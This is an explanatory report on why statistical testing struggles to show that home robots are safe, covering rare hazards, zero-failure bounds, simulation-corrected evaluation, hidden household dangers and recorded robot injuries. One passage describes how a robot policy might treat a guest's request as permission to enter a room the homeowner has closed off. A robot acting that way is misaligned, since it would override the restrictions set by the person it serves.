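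Even if the cup were the robot's only hazard, 10,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Their argument is that rarity alone explains why testers don't see an accident, whereas Koopman's is that there are so many different hazards that repairing the ones testers do see may achieve little.

The curse of rarity makes a random sample less informative, even in a small set of scenarios. A robot that places one kind of cup on one kind of table can still have an accident that has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. This problem is different from the curse of dimensionality, mathematicians' term for the growth in combinations.

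Liu and Feng are particularly concerned with training. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and the training program estimates the direction of each one from a batch of examples. If nearly all the examples are uneventful, most of the batch adds random noise to the estimate and almost no information about safety.

Liu and Feng measure rarity by a number r, which is 6 if one example in a million is safety-critical. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance (a measure of noise) of the estimate is at least 10^r times as large as it would be if the program ignored the uneventful examples. Reducing variance by a factor of a million through more data alone would require a million times as many examples. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, which is true in terms of r, but in terms of probability it means that events ten times rarer require about ten times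 as much data.

The proof assumes that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether it is safety-critical. Liu and Feng say that these assumptions keep the theory simple and need not hold exactly in practice. The second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's settings are still close to random.

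Leaving out the uneventful examples requires someone to identify the useful ones first. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, warn that crashes alone are not enough. The network also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash, because otherwise it is trained only on what went wrong. For a home robot, near misses would include cups that wobbled at the edge of the table but did not fall.

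### How much of this applies to homes

The probability formula and the Good-Turing estimate apply to home robots just as they do to cars, but the numbers are harder to transfer. Researchers can compare cars by the mile, and Liu and Feng cite about one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. Home robots have no equally convenient unit, because an hour of folding laundry and an hour of carrying hot drinks involve very different dangers. Most household accidents with a slow robot would also be less severe than a motorway crash, so a frequency that is unacceptable for car crashes might be tolerable for dropped cups, though not for burns to children.

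*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the curse of rarity from cars to robots in general, including household robots. It classes their safety among problems that are both complex and rare. Feng is also an author of this paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper mentions that robots have hurt people, but it gives no injury rate and doesn't sort the injuries by cause. Dorofeev and colleagues also state that the most dangerous household cases often lie in the long tail, but their experiment with the can didn't measure this.

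The long tail in homes is therefore inferred from the large number of household combinations, experience with self-driving cars and older data about software. Injury records could provide partial evidence by showing whether a few causes account for most injuries. But they would leave out near misses, and calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many tasks robots had completed safely. To measure the tail, a company would have to record the number of hazardous events of each kind and the total number of tasks in many different homes.

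Such records can't yet go back very far. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Figure placed its third-generation humanoid in real homes for early testing in late 2025. In the company's later trial in 30 homes, the robot failed to finish 44% of its chores. A robot at this stage may well have common hazards too. If so, a list of the most frequent accidents would help its makers more than a search for very rare ones.

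Common problems can persist even in mature products. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi incidents, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, happen in situations too common to count as edge cases. Figure's trial of 420 attempts was too small to show whether its robot's risks come from common situations or edge cases. Even a hazard that causes an accident in 1 of every 10,000 chores would have had only about a 4% chance of causing one during the trial.

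## How many trials without an accident would show that a home robot is safe?

A trial as small as Figure's will probably miss a rare accident. But if a series of trials has no accidents, a short formula gives an upper limit on how common accidents can be.

### The zero-failure bound

The chance that n independent trials all pass without an accident is again (1 - p)^n, where p is now the unknown chance of an accident in one trial. The more dangerous the robot, the less likely such a run is. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

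(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3.

| Trials without an accident | 95% upper limit on accidents per trial |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 420 | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Even if none of Figure's 420 attempts had caused harm, the upper limit on the accident rate would be 1 in 140. At that rate, a household that asks for one chore a day could still have two or three accidents a year. The last row matches the invented rate for the falling cup. At one minute per trial, a single robot would need 57 years to complete that many trials.

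A 95% confidence level means that a robot with an accident rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. If a company tested 100 such robots, on average at most five would pass. The 95% is not the chance that the robot is safe.

### Thirty years with a thousand robots

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator accepts at most one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years, where a robot-year is one robot working in a home for a year. A fleet of 100,000 robots could then cause up to ten serious injuries a year. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury, which would take 1,000 test robots 30 years.

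A single injury during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 robot-years, and even an acceptable robot is quite likely to cause one. A robot that exactly meets the regulator's target would injure three people on average in 30,000 robot-years and have only a 5% chance of injuring nobody. A robot would have to be about 28 times safer than the target to have a 90% chance of finishing the test without an injury.

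A fleet of 100,000 robots would accumulate 30,000 robot-years in less than four months. But the company would already have sold those robots, so it would be testing them on its customers. If the robots were ten times as dangerous as the regulator allows, they would seriously injure about 30 people in that time.

### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before home robots existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

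Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from the effect of earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each bug causes failures much less often than the one before.

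Testing takes less time when software makes few decisions and engineers can test each one quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. This might help with a function such as deciding what to do when a smoke alarm sounds, if a simulator can reproduce the situation. It helps much less with a policy that chooses new movements several times a second.

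Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t0 hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t0 / (t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

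Both papers also reject the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of two parts of a system, because the failures may not be independent, as with the spills and bumps at a party. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a separate checker misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous mistakes. If those failures were independent, a dangerous mistake would get past the checker in one of every million tasks, and a few thousand trials of each part could support that claim. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so a situation that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail. A glass table that confuses the policy's cameras may well confuse the checker too.

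Home robots may not have to be as safe as aircraft. If a robot in the illustrative fleet works two hours a day, its target is one serious injury per 7.3 million working hours. Civil aviation's requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is more than 100 times stricter. The robot's target is still close to one failure per 10 million hours, the level at which Butler and Finelli start using the term "ultrareliability".

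The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It uses the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

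That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do sometimes kill people, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

Less serious events are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving for the fleet, would show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A home-robot company could likewise measure the rate of broken cups long before the rate of serious injuries. But a low rate of broken cups is little evidence of a low rate of burns unless the two have the same causes.

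### Starting with some confidence

The zero-failure bound uses only the trial results. A manufacturer usually has other evidence, such as simulations, a mathematical check of the emergency stop, or experience with earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trials. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible accident rate before the test and updates these probabilities afterwards. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when the test produces few or no accidents, an arbitrary choice of these probabilities can determine the result.

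Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states how confident they are that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, and the lowest failure rate any real car could achieve. Many sets of probabilities fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

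In this worst case, a robot that has no accidents in the test either just meets the goal, with an accident rate of g, or just misses the required limit, with a rate of about p. These are the safe and unsafe robots that are hardest to tell apart with an accident-free test. Raising confidence that the robot is safe from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. An accident-free test of n robot-years multiplies them by about e^(n(p - g)).

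In the illustrative fleet, p is one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years. Suppose the engineering goal is 100 times stricter.

| Confidence before the test that the robot meets the goal | Robot-years without a serious injury |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. RAND estimated that 275 million miles were needed, but an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the car's safety needs 69 million, and one with 10% needs 476 million.

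The last row of the table shows how much depends on the starting confidence. An assessor who is already 95% confident doesn't need a test, so the safety case depends entirely on earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a rough way to judge evidence from a company's past products. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. In the fleet example, each success would be a robot that had met a goal 100 times stricter than the regulator's limit, and all eight would have to be similar to the new robot. Companies now delivering their first home robots have no such record.

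Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the neural network and verifiable by conventional methods, is a more practical source of confidence. In a car, this system might only have to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Designing one for a home robot is harder because stopping can itself cause harm, as with the robot carrying soup.

In one example with 43 deaths during testing, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while RAND's approach requires about 5 billion. No amount of testing without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it might be.

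### Test homes and customers' homes

Like the Good-Turing estimate, all these calculations assume that the trials resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary considerably between users, and that engineers had no method for predicting its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Even 30 years of testing can fail to show that a robot is safe if the households in the test differ from customers' households. Suppose a company completes its 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury, but only 2% of the test homes have a toddler, compared with 20% of customers' homes. The test then includes only 600 robot-years with toddlers, and by the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the injury rate in those homes is one per 200 robot-years. If the robot is dangerous only to toddlers, it could injure one person per 1,000 robot-years across all customers'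 homes, which is ten times the regulator's limit.

Repeated trials in one home are also not independent. If the danger comes from a feature of the home, such as a glass table or a steep staircase, the thousandth trial there adds little to the first. Figure's 420 attempts took place in 30 homes. Even if Figure had chosen those homes at random from its future customers' homes, and the robot had proved safe in all 30, the robot could still be dangerous in up to 9.5% of customers' homes. More attempts in the same 30 homes would not lower that percentage.

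*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to trials that may influence one another. In its examples, several failures in a row require more testing afterwards than the same number spread out, because a cluster suggests that one failure makes the next more likely.

### A robot that keeps changing

The bound applies only to the version of the policy that was tested, as would the result of an exhaustive test. If a company with 1,000 test robots updates the policy every month, each version accumulates about 83 robot-years of testing. Even if no one is injured during that month, the upper bound for that version is about one serious injury per 28 robot-years.

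A repair can introduce a new fault, so the earlier evidence may not apply to the new version, even though most updates are small and throwing all that evidence away seems wasteful. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They conclude that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair.

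Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence carries over from one version to the next. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the original version. If the assessor is 99% confident that an update made the car no less safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed. This is because the assessor believed specifically that the first version was probably 100 times safer than human drivers, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, so a home robot sold in a new country would similarly need more evidence.

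A manufacturer could argue that a new policy leaves the overall accident rate roughly constant if the safety system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a new policy makes different mistakes for the safety system to catch.

Releasing the robot in stages limits harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with little exposure and uses each safe period to justify the next. The first customers would still be part of a test, but there would be fewer of them.

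### What counts as a failure

A company can apply the bound only to events it records. Like Figure, robot-learning researchers mostly record whether the robot finished its task, not whether it did anything dangerous on the way. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical scoring system for picking up an object and putting it down. The robot scores 0 if it never grasps the object, 0.25 if it lets the object slip, and 1 if it completes the task.

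That order makes sense for measuring skill but can be backwards for safety. With a cup of hot tea, for example, the robot that never picked it up is the least dangerous of the three.

Even a company that records safety failures can miss an important detail, which is the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous action. They show that if the records list only "failures", without the type, an assessment can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In a home robot's records, stopping unnecessarily for a cushion would look the same as failing to stop for a child.

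Also, when a monitor or a remote operator stops the robot, nobody sees whether it would have hurt someone. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing what would have happened from the recorded data, but the result depends on the model used.

### Adding simulated trials

Most robot-learning studies test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela and colleagues. Even if none of those trials included an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate would be between 7% and 14%. After each real trial, someone has to put the objects back and write down the result. Simulated trials take much less work, but a simulator can be wrong about friction, lighting or how objects touch.

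Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run the policy in a real scene and in a simulated copy of it, and calculate

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score - simulated score) over the matched pairs.

For example, if the policy averages 80% in 2,000 simulations but scores 6 percentage points lower in the real scenes than in their simulated copies, the estimate is 74%. The method also gives a range that contains the true average with a chosen level of confidence, even with few real trials.

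The method was tested with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, 60 real trials, each paired with a matching simulation, and 700 further simulations gave a range 14% narrower than the real trials alone. Matching that narrower range took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without simulations. For π0, a general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, the saving was over 20%.

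In another experiment with π0, the simulation results did not predict which real trials would go well, and the method saved no real trials. The saving also levels off as simulations are added, because they can't remove the uncertainty in the correction. When the team ran up to 50,000 simulations, nearly all of the benefit came from the first 5,000.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives how many real trials a related method can save. This depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together in proportion and 0 if they have no such relationship. With unlimited simulations, the method can save at most a fraction r^2 of the real trials, or 36% for a correlation of 0.6 and 81% for 0.9. Badithela and colleagues caution that when there are few real trials, the ranges from this method may contain the true average less often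 than they should. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need for matched pairs by training a neural network to relate simulated results to real ones.

If a saving of 25% applied to the illustrative fleet, 1,000 robots would still need more than 22 years. But these methods estimate average performance, and Luo and colleagues state in a footnote that rare, extreme outcomes are important but outside their focus. For rare accidents, the zero-failure bound also limits the correction. If a company ran 60 matched pairs and never saw a real accident that the simulator had failed to predict, such accidents could still happen in up to 4.9% of real trials, and running another million simulations would not lower that limit.

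## Where in a household do the edge cases hide?

Testers can't rely on chance to reveal rare accidents, so they have to look for them. A test plan lists factors with a few levels each, and it can miss a danger for several reasons. The robot's cameras may not show the danger. It may depend on how two objects are connected, or on something that happened during an earlier chore. It may exist only within a few centimetres of a limit. Steam or a mirror can also make several parts of the robot fail at once, and people and pets, unlike furniture, can act on the robot.

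### What the cameras don't show

Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands someone a glass. The robot has to recognise, locate and grip the glass, and ordinary cameras may provide enough information for that. But a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and the robot can carry either. The hot one burns the person who takes it, but a tester who counts completed handovers would record a success.

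A robot's policy chooses movements from sensor readings, so it has no basis for treating two states differently if they produce the same readings, however many images it was trained on. If 1 glass in 50 is dangerously hot but looks like the rest, a robot that always hands the glass over will burn someone about once in 50 handovers, and a robot that never hands one over can't do the chore. To tell the glasses apart, the robot needs a heat sensor or an indirect clue, such as steam or having just taken the glass out of the dishwasher.

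Tsai and colleagues also list electrical voltage, chemical contamination, sharp edges and friction as properties that are hard to see. A container's contents matter too, since a full cup needs more care near a laptop than an empty one. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University compares lifting a rigid closed box with lifting an open container that has things in it, which can spill even when the movement is the same.

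A simulator can represent a property such as temperature without giving the robot any way to detect it. OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, tracks temperature and fire. But in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on its simulated chores, policies receive only colour images, depth measurements and readings of the robot's own joints. They cannot detect that an object is hot unless it steams or glows.

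Robots can use this kind of information when they have it. Tsai and colleagues cite experiments with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks unsafe ones. The filter restricted a robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge, and it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Nobody knows how often home robots will misjudge properties they can't see. Tsai and colleagues propose repeating the handover with cold, warm and dangerously hot glasses, but they report no experiments of their own.

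### Links between objects

A test plan that describes objects one at a time leaves out the connections between them. Ten objects on a table form 45 pairs. If each pair can be either linked or separate, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of links, even if no object moves. Hardly any of these patterns ever occur, and on most tables nothing is tied to anything else, so testers have good reason to leave links out.

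A robot moving the lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher could go wrong in several ways. It might not notice the loop. It might notice the loop but fail to predict that moving the lamp will drag the pitcher. Or it might predict this but have movement limits that cover only collisions between its arm and the pitcher. Each failure needs a different fix, and engineers can't tell from the broken pitcher alone which one occurred.

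Tsai and colleagues suggest a paired test in which the tester changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same. A robot that moves the lamp identically in both runs has ignored the cord, even if the pitcher is undamaged. When the pitcher hides part of the cord, the robot should look from another side or ask the user before it moves anything.

The closest experimental evidence comes from CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out which areas a robot should avoid. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misinterpreting the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. When the boundary was correct, the robot did not cross it. That is a small sample, and the robot was walking rather than moving lamps. Still, a robot that reliably avoids the pitcher would have the same problem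 if it did not identify the cord as a hazard.

### What earlier chores leave behind

In a home, each chore starts with whatever the last one left behind, whereas testers usually put everything back before each run, and a simulator can reset a whole house instantly. A floor stays wet after the robot mops it, and a pan stays hot after the robot moves on to the laundry. If one earlier chore can affect the next, the 54 tests in the small plan for the cup become 54 × 54 = 2,916 ordered pairs. With two earlier chores, there are 157,464 sequences.

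Washable paint folded inside a dark cloth is one such hazard. The robot may lose track of the restriction on using the cloth when it switches chores, treat an attempted rinse as a completed one, or confuse two similar cloths. A log entry that reads "cleaned" prevents none of these mistakes, because it shows only that the robot carried out the cleaning steps, not that they removed the paint.

Tsai and colleagues would test for them by presenting the same final scene every time and varying only its history. In one run the robot has checked that the cloth is clean, in another someone interrupted the rinsing, and in a third the robot only recorded the rinsing as complete. The tester then measures how much paint remains in the cloth and how much ends up on a replaceable piece of white fabric. The tester can also move the cloth or add a lookalike to see whether the robot keeps track of the right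 one.

An interruption can also undo a correct decision. Suppose the robot notices the looped lamp cord and waits, and then someone gives it another chore. When it returns to the lamp, it may have forgotten the loop or rely on a safety check it made before somebody moved the pitcher.

Researchers have made some progress on this. SafeMem, a memory system that Tsai and colleagues cite, keeps track of objects after they leave the camera's view, and its developers tried it on a real robot arm. SafeManip, a benchmark, includes a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool. However, SafeManip gets its information about contamination from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

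### Values close to a limit

A cup falls off a table if its centre ends up beyond the edge. Suppose a robot's placement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an invented figure. The accompanying table shows how quickly the risk decreases as the robot aims further from the edge.

| Intended distance from the edge | Chance that the cup falls | Chance that 20 tests all pass |
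|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 in 6 | 3% |
| 2 cm | 1 in 44 | 63% |
| 3 cm | 1 in 740 | 97% |
| 4 cm | 1 in 32,000 | 99.9% |
| 5 cm | 1 in 3.5 million | Over 99.99% |

At 1 cm from the edge, testers will almost certainly notice the problem. At 5 cm, a robot that places 20 cups a day would drop one about once every 480 years. At 3 cm, the same robot usually passes all 20 tests and then drops a cup about every five weeks. A test plan that covers only "at the edge" and "in the middle" leaves out distances like 3 cm.

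Some failures need several conditions at once, partly because small disturbances add up. Suppose a cup stands 2.5 cm from the edge of a table, and a camera error, a slipping tablecloth and a bump can each move it 1 cm closer. Any two would leave it half a centimetre from falling, and all three would push it over.

Real errors may include more large mistakes than a bell curve predicts. Robots may also have trouble detecting when they are near a limit, as the model did in the small experiment with a can on a simulated table.

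### Glass, mirrors, steam and darkness

Many depth sensors send out infrared light and measure what comes back. Clear glass lets most of this light through, so a sensor pointed at a glass table may measure the distance to the floor instead of the tabletop. A mirror reflects the light onto other objects, which then seem to be behind the wall. Steam scatters the light. In darkness, a colour camera captures very little, though a depth sensor with its own infrared light can keep working.

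These conditions are especially dangerous because they can make a robot's backups fail too. Suppose a policy, a safety monitor and an emergency-stop system each miss a nearby person once in 1,000 tasks. If these failures were independent, all three would coincide once in a billion tasks. But if all three systems use the same cameras, and steam blinds those cameras in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, all three will fail together about 100,000 times as often.

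Even separate sensors don't help if the components share one description of the room. Tsai and colleagues point out that the planner, monitor and controller can each work as designed while relying on the same out-of-date description. If a child has walked in since the last update, none of them will react.

Chen and colleagues included steam-filled rooms and low light among the starting situations for their hazard analysis. A language model then wrote the hazard scenarios, so they are plausible but not evidence that a robot has failed in these ways. Moderate changes in lighting may matter less than expected, since they hardly affected one policy in the earlier simulated tests, but a dark hallway or a steamy bathroom is a much bigger change.

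### People and animals

In the worked example that counted household scenes, the nearest person varied only in distance and activity. In a real home, people also touch the robot, pull on it and tell it what to do.

Chen and colleagues' system considers attributes of children such as sudden sideways movement and unpredictability. These suit a child who runs past, but a child who climbs on the robot also changes its balance. Suppose a robot weighs 30 kg, about as much as NEO, and its wheeled base extends 20 cm in front of its centre of mass. It would tip forward if the turning effect of everything hanging beyond the front of the base exceeded 30 × 0.2 = 6 kilogram-metres.

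A 5 kg shopping bag held 70 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass is 50 cm beyond the edge of the base, so it adds a tipping moment of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 kg·m. A 15 kg child hanging from the arm 50 cm in front of the centre of mass is 30 cm beyond the edge and adds 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 kg·m. The robot stays upright with either load alone, so a tester who tried them separately would approve both. With both loads, the total is 7.0 kg·m and the robot falls towards the child.

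Older people may use the robot as a handrail. The same robot tips over under a steady horizontal push of more than about 59 newtons at a height of 1 metre, roughly the force needed to lift 6 kg. Someone who stumbles and grabs the robot could easily push harder than that.

Engineers may program a robot to back away when it bumps into someone, because that reduces the force of the collision. But if an older person is leaning on the robot, they could fall when it backs away. The touch sensors may measure a similar force in both cases, so the robot would also need to detect whether the person is standing steadily.

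Pets are low to the ground, move quickly, and sleep in odd places. A cat can be inside the pile of laundry the robot is about to lift, or a dog can pull at the tablecloth while the robot puts down a cup. ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, covers domestic animals where relevant, but the robot still needs a rule that includes them and a way to recognise them under a blanket. Wild animals are even easier to overlook, and robot lawnmowers have already injured hedgehogs.

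Visitors bring conditions that the household doesn't otherwise have. Knives on a low shelf may pose little danger in a childless couple's home until their grandnephew comes to stay. Visitors also give the robot orders. Tsai and colleagues describe a homeowner who has closed one room to the robot, and a guest who asks it to fetch something from there. They note that current robot policies generally receive observations and an instruction, with no protected record of who may change a safety rule. The policy may therefore treat the guest's request as permission to enter the room.

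Manufacturers can foresee much of the misuse, because people already misuse ordinary appliances. *Hazards in Daily Life?* (Song, Ouyang et al., 2024) cites an estimate that unattended equipment causes 31% of cooking fires. People who now leave a pan on the stove may well ask a robot to watch it. 1X can block NEO from cooking, but it can't stop an owner from leaving a hot pan where NEO is tidying up. Owners might also hang coats over the robot's cameras or ask it to steady a ladder.

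Too few robots work in homes to provide the injury figures that would show which of these situations need the most testing. But the calculations for the child and the older person show that such accidents are physically possible, so a test plan can include them before anyone gets hurt.

### When one safeguard causes another accident

In Chen and colleagues' example, a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard for a child. Every part of the robot works, but the soup keeps moving when the bowl stops, so braking harder makes a collision less likely but a scald more likely.

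That scenario came from a language model, but the conflict is real. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) measured it in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*. They had a robot arm move water in a cylindrical container 8 cm across and triggered emergency stops at two points along the same path. An ordinary stop slowed the arm quickly, with some smoothing. A spill-aware stop also used a prediction of how the water would swing to try to keep its surface within 5 degrees of its resting position in the container.

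The table gives their results for water 6 cm deep. The last column is calculated from the tilt and the width of the container, treating the water's surface as flat.

| Place and type of stop | Time to stop | Largest tilt of the water | Rise at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1, ordinary | 0.72 s | 26.4° | 20 mm |
| Point 1, spill-aware | 0.99 s | 5.0° | 3.5 mm |
| Point 2, ordinary | 0.70 s | 8.9° | 6 mm |
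| Point 2, spill-aware | 0.68 s | 5.7° | 4 mm |

With 1 cm of free space above the water, only the ordinary stop at point 1 would have caused a spill. Avoiding that spill made the stop 0.27 seconds longer. The arm was moving at about half a metre per second, so if both stops slowed it evenly, the spill-aware stop carried it about 7 cm further, which could be enough to hit a child. At point 2, the spill-aware stop took no longer than the ordinary one, so a tester who braked only there would have found almost no conflict between stopping quickly and avoiding a spill.

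The robot also needs an accurate model of what it is carrying. Hynninen and Kyrki model the water as a swinging pendulum whose length depends on the width of the container and the depth of the water. When they deliberately set this length 50% too high, the tilt reached 7.7 degrees. They note that mugs are harder to model than cylinders because their shapes are more complicated. Their method also treats all directions as equally hazardous, but a child may be on only one side of the robot.

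To test this conflict, Tsai and colleagues propose comparing two deliveries that differ only in whether the container holds water. If someone walks in front of the robot, its normal braking is safe when the container is empty but splashes the person when it is full. Braking more gently avoids both hitting and splashing the person only if the robot starts to brake sooner, so it has to account for the load before anyone appears.

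Cutting the power can create a similar conflict. It is a standard way to make a machine safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, the safety engineer Michele Silva warned that a humanoid that loses power can fall and crush someone. Some models weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg). An abrupt stop can also protect the robot's arm but leave the lamp cord pulled tight around the pitcher.

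### Accidents on record

CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, lay down on the floor for a nap while her robot vacuum was running, and it sucked in her hair. She couldn't turn it off and called the emergency services from the floor. Four firefighters freed her, and she lost some hair but wasn't seriously injured. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) says the vacuum ran for more than a minute after it caught her hair. Crowe first identified it as a Roomba, but iRobot, which makes Roombas, said it was not one of its models.

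This accident combined a running vacuum, a person asleep at floor level, hair within its reach and an off switch that she couldn't use in time. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the vacuum had "apparently" mistaken her hair for dust. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

Napping on the floor was also ordinary. According to CBS News, many older South Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, and Western beds became widely available in the country only in the 1990s. A company that tested its vacuum only in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed could easily have missed the danger.

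More recently, humanoid robots have hurt children at public shows. Around the start of June 2026, a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The robot punched the air and spun around before its leg hit the boy, who bent over and fell, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China*. Chinese state media reported that he was not seriously hurt, according to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026). His parents went to the police, and some commentators called for buffer zones at robot shows, as TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports.

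The incident combined a routine with fast kicks, a boy within reach and a lack of clear barriers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry in a public collection of reports about harm from AI, identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that the exact cause of the kick is not established. Some viewers suggested that the robot had misjudged its spin, but it may have performed the routine as intended while the boy was standing in the path of its kick.

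A month earlier, another robot tripped and fell during a performance at a school sports day in Xinjiang, then started kicking at the performers around it, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). The performers backed away, and NDTV mentions no injuries. NDTV says the robot fell because the number of people confused it, but offers no evidence.

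The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents includes two similar accidents. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that hit a child in the face with its arm while dancing in a shopping mall. According to the entry, this happened because the robot failed to detect the child. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a martial-arts demonstration at a museum in Xiangyang, where a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family reached a settlement with the museum operator. The girl was within range of a kicking routine, but the entry gives no technical cause.

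AI software wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views, so the details need confirmation. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of nobody seriously hurt by a humanoid. That is no longer true if the later report from Xiangyang is accurate.

These accidents can't be used to estimate how often humanoids hurt people, because a video of a robot kicking a child spreads more widely than one of an uneventful show. The robots were also entertaining a crowd rather than doing chores. But a show is much easier to control than a home. The organisers can know the routine in advance, and a barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented all three injuries to children, whereas a home robot has to work within reach of the family.

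### Factors that nobody listed

The worked count of 8.3 billion household scenes includes a row for what the nearest person is doing, and "sleeping" might well be one of its eight levels, but no row covers hair. A company could run every one of those scenes without finding the kind of accident that happened to the woman in Changwon.

A larger random sample from the same list wouldn't help either. An accident that requires an unlisted factor can happen in customers' homes but not in any of these tests.

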